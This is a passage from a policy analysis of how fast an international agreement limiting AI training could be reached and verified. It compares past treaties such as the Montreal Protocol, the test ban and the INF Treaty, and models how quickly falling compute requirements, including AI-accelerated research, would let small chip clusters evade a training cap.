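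Tegmark's alternative is to develop only "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes such as medicine or safer driving. Each country would require companies to show, with numbers, that a system is safe before they build or release it, as countries already do for jet engines. Tegmark thinks America and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow. This needs no initial treaty, but both governments must believe that they can't control AGI, because a government that thinks it can will see the other's caution as an opportunity.

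### From leading to pacing

Anthropic's public position changed during 2026. Amodei signed the July statement on pacing and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken.

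Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is also a reason for caution about *2028*, since tighter controls on Chinese competitors would help its business.

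A country that leads can slow down for a while and still be ahead. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China gains half a month every month and catches up in two years. If the lead is only six months, China catches up in one year. By the time China catches up, the United States must either have an agreement or start racing again.

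## How long past agreements took, and what decided their speed

Governments have occasionally agreed on something important within two years, but most past agreements took far longer.

The table divides each agreement's history into three intervals. The time counted for talks includes failed rounds, so a treaty that diplomats finished in ten days can still show eight years of talks.

| Agreement | Negotiators | First credible warning to talks | Talks to signature | Signature to working verification |
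|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Many countries | 1945–46: 1 year | Failed | None |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Many countries | 1945–54: 9 years | 1954–56: 2 years | 1956–62: 6 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Many countries | 1945–65: 20 years | 1965–68: 3 years | 1968–72: 4 years, declared sites only |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | Many countries | 1991–96: 5 years | 1996–97: 10 months | 1997–2009: 12 years to cover 85 countries |
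| Geneva Protocol on poison gas | Many countries | 1915–25: 10 years | 1925: 6 weeks | Never |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Many countries | 1915–80: 65 years | 1980–93: 13 years | 1993–97: 4 years |
| Ozone treaties | Many countries | 1974–81: 7 years | 1981–87: 6 years | 1987–90: 3 years, mostly self-reporting |
| Paris climate agreement | Many countries | 1988–91: 3 years | 1991–2015: 24 years | 2015–24: 9 years, mostly self-reporting |
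| Hotline | US and USSR | 1962: 2 months | 1962–63: 6 months | Nothing to verify |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | US, USSR and Britain | 1954–55: 1 year | 1955–63: 8 years | Immediate, with existing sensors |
| First strategic arms and missile defence agreements | US and USSR | 1964–69: 6 years | 1969–72: 2.5 years | Immediate, with existing satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US and USSR | 1977–81: 4 years | 1981–87: 6 years | 1987–88: 7 months |

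The warning dates are partly a matter of judgement. The early nuclear entries start in 1945, when the United States used the bomb, although physicists had seen by 1939 that one might be possible. The climate entry starts in 1988, when governments set up a panel to assess the evidence, although scientists had given warnings before then. The strategic arms entry starts with President Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze the US and Soviet arsenals, and the INF entry with European alarm at new Soviet missiles.

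Only four of the twelve efforts led to a signed agreement within about two years of the start of talks: the IAEA, the Additional Protocol, the Geneva Protocol and the hotline. None of these required a great power to give up its weapons or an important industry.

### Are two countries faster than many?

Excluding the Baruch Plan, the seven broad agreements took a median of three years to negotiate, and the four between the superpowers took a little over four years. With so few cases, changing one start date can shift these medians. The two would be almost equal if the Additional Protocol's talks were counted from 1993, when the IAEA began its main programme of inspection reform. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that two countries bargain faster than many.

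The superpowers did save time before and after the talks. They usually began negotiating within a few years of the warning and could verify each other's compliance within a year of signing, whereas broad agreements had no working verification until at least three years after signing.

The superpowers also agreed to less. The hotline was a communications link and limited no weapons. The 1972 agreement on strategic arms froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty, which required the two countries to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit inspectors, took six years to negotiate, including more than a year when the talks had broken down.

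A deal between the United States and China could be reached quickly if it covered only what each can already see the other doing. A cap on training that needs inspectors inside data centres would probably take longer, as the INF Treaty did.

### How ozone went quickly

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Each CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to *Vienna Convention at 40*, a history from the United Nations Environment Programme.

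Progress on protecting the ozone layer was slow at first. Estimates of the damage changed from year to year, and opponents used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the theory that CFCs caused it. UNEP began drafting a treaty in 1981, according to Resources' *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*. The result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, provided for research and further talks but set no limits on CFCs.

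That year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Talks on limits began in December 1986. Nine months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to *Global environmental politics*, an analysis from MIT.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* how weak the evidence had looked. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists thought the Antarctic hole was an anomaly. Firm evidence against CFCs came in March 1988, six months after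 the signing.

This suggests that governments can accept expensive limits before experts agree on the danger. However, the experts had agreed on what was known and what was still uncertain. From 1984, about 150 scientists from several countries worked on a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. The governments accepted this common account, then acted on the risk. Benedick thinks that governments with such different starting positions could not have reached a deal without a shared body of data. The *International AI Safety Report* could provide a similar shared account for AI.

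The companies mattered at least as much. The European Community led the opposition, and Benedick's team once found an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. DuPont, the largest producer, had more to gain from limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that limits offered DuPont a more profitable market in new chemicals just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how the industry first opposed binding rules and later supported them.

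Governments could start with modest limits because they expected to revise them. The Montreal Protocol set up expert panels to review the evidence, and its members expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* shows that they adopted an interim procedure for handling countries that broke the rules only in 1990, a year after the treaty took effect.

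That order suited a problem where the harm depends on total emissions, because minor cheating by one country did little damage and left the others time to respond. A single secret project to build a superintelligence, by contrast, might do all the damage at once.

### The test ban took ten days, after eight years

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll. Its scientists expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was equal to about 15 million. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and to people on a nearby atoll, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which reprints a State Department history.

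The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the next year, but as part of a disarmament plan that the United States was certain to reject. The technical questions were easier than the political ones. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes a 1958 conference at which experts concluded, after two months, that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban on all tests. The experts also recommended an international body that could inspect suspicious sites.

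The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted nearly three years without a treaty, but the talks got stuck on inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. By the time the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962, the negotiators had met 353 times, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

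The halt on nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed its tests. In September 1961, the American and British leaders responded by offering to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance. The Soviet Union refused, and in 1962 the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions.

In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again ruled out inspections, but this time accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The negotiators finished in ten days. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the ban did not need inspectors because it left out underground tests.

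Khrushchev had rejected much the same idea 22 months earlier, so the change was political. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev also hoped to isolate China, a rival that was likely to refuse to join, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

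The quick agreement had drawbacks. To win over his military chiefs, President Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Once most of the fallout was gone, the public also lost interest in a full ban. Governments didn't finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

An AI deal could go the same way. If governments agreed to keep the most alarming models off the market, companies could continue to develop them in private, and voters who no longer saw the danger might stop asking for further limits.

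### How nuclear inspection was rebuilt after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The agency's inspectors started with research reactors, and by the early 1970s their rules covered every nuclear site a country declared. The inspectors had very little power to look for undeclared ones.

The negotiators left this gap for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists several that experts have proposed: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, doubted that most countries could build everything they needed on their own, and thought governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

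In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had come close to building a nuclear bomb. Some of the work had taken place in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

The IAEA made some repairs quickly. In 1992 it used its existing powers to demand earlier information about new nuclear plants. But inspectors needed new legal powers to visit undeclared sites, and the agency spent years on legal analysis, field trials and consultations before formal negotiations began in July 1996. Some 70 countries took part, by the IAEA's count, and they finished in April 1997. The agency's board approved the result, the Additional Protocol, in May.

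The IAEA's approval of the protocol did not in itself give inspectors new access anywhere. Diamond reported in *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* that each of the 131 countries with full inspection agreements would have to adopt it separately. By March 2009, 85 countries without nuclear weapons had done so, but Iran, Egypt, Argentina and Brazil were among those that had not. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 138 countries were applying the protocol at the end of 2021.

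Rosenthal and colleagues give much of the credit to American leadership and to the nuclear powers, which volunteered to accept some of the new measures themselves. They also note that Iraq had just lost a war and couldn't influence the discussions. That makes the case a poor precedent for AI, because if somebody discovered a secret training project in China or the United States, that country's government would take part in the discussions and probably have a veto.

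Baker's review of inspections gives some encouraging evidence about how well the rebuilt system works. It covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. But few countries are known to have attempted serious cheating under these systems, and very successful cheating might still be secret.

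All the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting AI inspections early, with a limited system that governments can expand when they are more worried. Engineers would also need to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker thinks that with this preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome.

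The nuclear inspection system took 35 years to grow from its first inspections in 1962 to the Additional Protocol. IAEA members could adopt some improvements, such as new equipment, by majority vote, but changes that needed approval from national legislatures took years longer. An AI treaty could save some of that time by giving its inspectors flexible powers at the start.

### What explains the speed

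The number of parties only partly explains how long negotiations took. About 70 countries negotiated the Additional Protocol in ten months, while three countries spent eight years on the test ban. A large membership mostly causes delay after negotiations, when every legislature has to approve the text.

A recent scare can speed agreement, especially if negotiators already have something to sign. The Cuban missile crisis revived a proposal from 1961. When the Antarctic ozone hole appeared, governments had already agreed to keep discussing CFCs. The atomic bomb was a bigger shock than either, but the Baruch Plan for international control still failed because nobody had a version that both Washington and Moscow would accept. This supports the AI Futures Project's decision to publish Plan A before a crisis.

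Governments also give something up more readily when they have a substitute. DuPont had new chemicals to sell in place of CFCs, and generals could move their nuclear tests underground. Dasdan points out that armies could do most of what they wanted from poison gas with conventional weapons. Even so, a full ban with inspections took until the 1990s. Climate negotiators had no comparable substitute for carbon. Replacing CFCs cost billions of dollars and affected several major industries, but stopping global warming means restructuring economies that run on carbon, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

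In 1972, satellites could count missile launchers without any country having to admit inspectors, which saved years. Governments can also save time by leaving verification out, but they may regret it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Decades later, the United States rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect its companies' secrets.

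A limit is easier to enforce when there are few producers, but a handful of large companies can also organise effective opposition. In the ozone talks, European producers slowed progress, while DuPont eventually helped. Whether a company supported the new rules depended largely on whether it expected to make money from them.

The speed of an agreement can also depend on a change of leader, which diplomats cannot guarantee however well they prepare. Soviet leaders had refused on-site inspections for decades before Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in the INF Treaty.

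### How AI compares

AI has something in common with every one of these cases, but often lacks the feature that made agreement possible:

| Past case | Resemblance to AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The leading country may propose rules that preserve its lead | The Soviet Union was years from a bomb, while China is months behind in AI |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Builders need a scarce physical input | The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year |
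| Inspection after Iraq | Inspectors must find secret sites as well as check declared ones | The likeliest cheats are great powers |
| Chemical weapons | Civilian industry uses the same technology | Gas had limited military value and a strong taboo against it |
| Ozone | A few companies make the essential product, and experts disagree about the risk | Frontier AI has no close substitute |
| Climate | Limits could affect most of the economy | Far fewer companies and countries would have to stop |
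| Hotline | A misunderstanding between rivals could be disastrous | A direct line does nothing to control an AI system |
| Test ban | Governments could begin with the largest, most visible activities | A training run makes no explosion |
| Strategic arms, missile defence and INF | Two rivals own most of what the agreement would limit | Missiles can't be copied like software, and private companies didn't own them |

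Toner's comparison with uranium suggests that the most important difference for timing may be that the compute needed for a given AI system falls over time, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, though critics think a bomb could need much less. If the compute needed for a given AI system falls by two-thirds every year, inspectors who start with 10,000-chip sites would have to look for sites of about 40 chips five years later.

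Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them. For example, leading in AI brings prestige, while using poison gas brings disgrace. AI is also valuable to both armies and businesses, so a government that no longer feared its rivals' armies would still have an economic reason to race. These ratings are one author's judgments, but they fit the history above. Dasdan also notes that governments agreed on the main chemical and nuclear treaties only after armies had used the weapons, and with superintelligence they might not get a second chance.

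A country that is behind may also not want to negotiate. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up. Ferguson still thinks China should want a deal now, because its weakness leaves it open to a pre-emptive American attack. The Soviet Union didn't accept the Baruch Plan when it was behind, but Ferguson points out that Truman's government showed restraint while it alone had the bomb, and that Beijing has less reason to expect restraint today. That might persuade China to negotiate, but Ferguson fears it could also lead China to seize control of Taiwan's chip industry.

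The dates give a rough idea of what these precedents would mean for AI. Suppose serious talks on limiting training begin in January 2027:

| If the talks go as they did for... | Signature | Working verification |
|---|---|---|
| The first strategic arms agreements | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029, if no inspectors are needed |
| The INF Treaty | Early 2033 | Autumn 2033 |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention | About 2040 | About 2044 |

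In the earlier example of a dangerous model finished in January 2027, sixteen chips could train an equivalent model starting in 2032 if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. At the INF Treaty's pace, inspectors would arrive about a year too late to prevent that. An agreement reached at the pace of 1972 would come in time, but only if governments had already built the means to check compliance, as the superpowers had with their satellites.

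### The treaties that are missing from the list

Even this comparison may be too optimistic, because lists of treaties leave out most failed negotiations. The Baruch Plan is in the table only because it is famous. Wasil and colleagues note that START II, a later agreement to cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, never entered into force. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and would have been missing from such a list for years.

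Studying only completed treaties can make agreement look faster than it is, because it leaves out negotiations that are still deadlocked. Suppose governments start ten negotiations. Five produce treaties, after an average of five years, and the other five are still deadlocked after twenty. On that record, an eleventh negotiation would have only an even chance of producing a treaty within twenty years, but anyone who studied only the treaties would conclude that agreement takes about five.

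A fairer test would measure what share of all serious negotiations, including those that failed, had produced a working agreement after two, five and ten years. The most relevant cases for AI would be those in which great powers tried to limit something they still badly wanted.

Past timelines also overstate how long an agreement has to take, because negotiators were often in no hurry. Governments let chemical weapons talks drift for years because little seemed to depend on finishing them. Leaders who believed they had two years might move much faster, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in July 1963, although those two saved time by leaving out the part they couldn't agree on.

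## How fast the cost of building a given AI system falls

Judging by the precedents above, inspectors could start checking a limit on AI training by mid-2029 or not until the 2040s. By then, people may be able to build the systems the limit covers on machines too small to inspect. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the cost of training a given system falls.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

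*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models the fall in cost in two steps. A developer spends an amount i on hardware and gets b = f_h(i) operations. Training turns those operations into performance p = f_a(b). Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same spending i buys higher performance p = f_a(f_h(i)) every year.

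As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more people can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 every year. After two years it costs $57 million, and after four years $3.2 million, which a small company could afford. A company that spends $1 billion at that point gets a system that would have cost about $311 billion at the start.

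New dangers should therefore appear first at a few rich companies, where governments can look for them. If the leader spends R times as much as a smaller group, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, the smaller group can train the same system log R / log r years later. With R = 1,000 and r = 4.2, the delay is just under five years. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders have also been raising their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

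A lead matters less for a task with a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a terrorist gains little from a more advanced model, and the weaker model remains dangerous even if others have a better one.

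### Chips and algorithms

According to Pilz and colleagues, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 1.4 times a year. Training costs fell much faster. Training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips improving at the usual rate would explain a fourfold fall over those four years. The remaining factor of about 50 must have come mostly from better algorithms and from chips specialised for the job.

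Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more for language models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. After three years, the same capability would need 1/27 of the original compute at the low end of that range and about 1/200,000 at the high end.

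### Why the estimates differ so much

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from using more compute, then attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

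The result depends heavily on how much researchers assume extra compute alone would have helped. Suppose AI systems can handle tasks four times as long as they could a year ago, and developers used five times as much compute to train them. If ten times the compute alone would have doubled task length, a fourfold increase would have taken 100 times the compute, so algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 20. If ten times the compute would have tripled task length, the same increase would have taken only about 18 times the compute, and algorithms account for a factor of about 3.7.

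*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a calculation of this kind and got a factor of about 3.5 per year. It estimated the effect of compute from only two families of models, and warns that the result may not hold for others.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates close to this one, all between 3 and 4 times a year. One is from Epoch AI, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the fall in the prices of open models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware.

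Another method is to find newer models that match an older one and compare how much compute each took to train. Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher drew a line through the models that needed the least compute for their level of ability, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year.

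This figure is higher partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, whereas the best-known estimate of 3 times covers only the earlier and larger stage. Many of the newer models also reason at length before they answer, so some of their savings in training compute come from using more compute when they run. Some were probably trained on the outputs of the stronger models they were catching up with, and developers may have tuned them to do well on the tests.

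The estimated rate of progress also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with a bit more compute. An old design might need a vast amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, estimated how much models improved each year for a fixed amount of training compute. Its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

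For a treaty, the useful number is how much compute a latecomer needs to copy an existing system, which is closer to what Scher measured. But a latecomer under a treaty might not have a stronger model to learn from, so a 60-fold fall per year is probably too fast. Epoch AI thinks the rate is severalfold per year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

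Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithmic research would miss the main cause unless it also covered collecting and cleaning data.

### When a small machine would be enough

A system that needs 10^27 FLOP to train in December 2026 would use ten times as much computation as the January 2027 model in the earlier example. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so about 300,000 of them could train the system in three months.

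Sixteen of these chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, perform about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Efficiency has to improve about 4,800-fold before they can train the system in that time, or 77,000-fold for a single chip. The same formula as in the earlier example gives these dates:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until sixteen chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
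|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.7 (2034) | 10.2 (2037) |
| 10 times | 3.7 (2030) | 4.9 (2031) |
| 60 times | 2.1 (early 2029) | 2.7 (2029) |

The dates are when a training run could start, and the run would take another year to finish. At the INF Treaty's pace, inspectors would be working by autumn 2033. That is a little early if efficiency triples every year, and about three years late if it rises tenfold a year.

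The table leaves out improvements in chips because the MIRI draft sets its limit in computing power, not dollars. A newer chip that does the work of four H100s would count as four. But cheaper chips affect who can afford to cheat. If a cheater's budget stays at $500,000, the cost of sixteen H100s in 2025, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, the 7.7 years becomes 5.9 and the 3.7 becomes 3.2.

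The calculation also assumes that cheaters work alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training methods could let many small sites work together on one large run. If communication between them caused no delay, a hundred clusters of sixteen chips could begin training after 3.5 years, even if efficiency only tripled each year.

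Other assumptions probably make the dates too early. The dates hold only if the group gets every new method as soon as anyone discovers it and has suitable data. The model also has to fit in the memory of a few chips while it trains, so researchers would need to make it much smaller as well as cheaper. For a single chip, shrinking the model could easily be harder than cutting its cost.

### Do the gains reach small training runs?

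The dates above depend on algorithms continuing to improve as steadily as they seem to have in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the past gains came from. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times each year.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

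They found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the amount of compute. It was 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. They estimated it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, about 350-fold at 2023 levels. Together, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

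The rise from 77-fold to 350-fold did not require a new invention. Developers were using the transformer in larger runs, where it had a greater advantage, and this did not help anyone who only wanted to copy a system from 2017. The cost of copying a fixed system may therefore fall much more slowly than the headline rate. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate it would take 21 years before sixteen chips were enough to build the 10^27 system. The few decades that Plan A predicts would then be about right.

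Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with little compute have benefited much less from better algorithms than the largest companies have. But their small runs were far smaller than any a treaty would need to restrict. They think progress may have been only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about two seconds. Even one H100 could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, which is the figure they use for a typical budget in 2023. A cheat with a small cluster could therefore use everything the field had learned by then.

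There are other reasons not to rely on the 21-year figure. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than modern ones, and covered improvements only up to 2023. They left out improvements in data and post-training, which may account for most recent progress. Scher, whose comparison includes both, found that newer real models matched older ones with a small fraction of the compute.

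The sudden jump that Scher and colleagues worry about could also be larger than the two years of progress they cite for the transformer. If the 77-fold figure for 2017 is right, another invention as large as the transformer would equal about four years of progress at 3 times a year, and would cut the 7.7 years in the table to less than four. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, or about two years of progress at the same rate.

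### Would a cap on compute slow the research?

If the value of the best ideas is clear only in large runs, a cap on compute makes them harder to find as well as to use. Researchers might drop an idea that would greatly improve a run of 10^27 FLOP because it looks like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, at 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

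*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts their finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept building larger data centres. Under a lasting cap, the same researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and those methods would undermine the treaty. No one can tell from past progress which explanation is right, because the leading companies have never had to work under a cap.

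A simple model from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of how much a cap might slow software progress. In the model, the rate of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. If a treaty cut K to a tenth, progress would slow to 10^−0.45, or 35 per cent, of its former rate. For sixteen chips, the deadline at 3 times a year would move from 7.7 years to almost 22.

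A 6.6-fold increase in research labour would return the rate to normal, because 6.6^0.55 is about 10^0.45. No company could hire that many good researchers, but AI might do the equivalent work. The model may overstate the effect of labour here, since researchers who can't run experiments don't find out which of their ideas are wrong. AI researchers also need chips to run on, so if inspectors limited all research compute, they would limit both L and K.

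A cap on individual training runs is weaker because a company that can't exceed 10^24 FLOP in one run can still do a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, unless the treaty also limits its total compute or requires approval for smaller runs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI is already adding to research labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It reviewed results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

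Researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

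Algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall AI progress did. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI progress comes from both training compute and algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. For example, suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, for a combined yearly gain of 9x. Doubling that pace means a yearly gain of 9², or 81x. Compute still supplies a factor of 3, so algorithms have to supply a factor of 27, which is 3³, or three years of their earlier progress in one year.

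In general, an overall speed-up of s means that algorithms improve by 3^(2s − 1) a year. The deadline for sixteen chips is very sensitive to s:

| Overall speed-up | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until sixteen chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 7.7 |
| 1.1 | 3.7 times | 6.4 |
| 1.4 | 7 times | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 22 times | 2.8 |
| 2.9 | 195 times | 1.6 |

By METR's central figure, a small cluster could start training today's 10^27 system in late 2029. An agreement negotiated as quickly as the first strategic arms talks would come only months before that.

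Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the pace could rise further, which the fixed rates in the table would not capture. She estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, close to the 12 times that staff informally report. As the easy discoveries run out, AI has to help more and more just to hold the pace steady. But better models also help more, and a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

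Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was still free to publish its main findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He adds that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

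The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the company was just later to adopt the same kind of training on a large scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates an industry-wide acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has sped up once, and there is less reason to expect it to happen again. The deadline would still be earlier than the old trend implies, for as long as the faster pace lasts.

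Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but thinks AI is responsible for less than half of it. A company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute to test their ideas, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. This would make a treaty easier to enforce than if AI were the main cause, because inspectors can count compute.

Governments may also learn about an acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A treaty triggered by such a threshold could easily start four months late, and if efficiency grows 22-fold a year, it would rise almost threefold in that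 time.

Faster research inside one company does not help somebody with sixteen chips until the company's methods leak or somebody else rediscovers them. Until then, it mostly adds to the leader's advantage. If new methods stayed secret for two years, the 2.8 years in the table would become 4.8. But rivals have usually matched the best models within months, so a treaty that relied on two years of secrecy would need far better security than the companies have had so far.

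## How fast finished models and chips reach more hands

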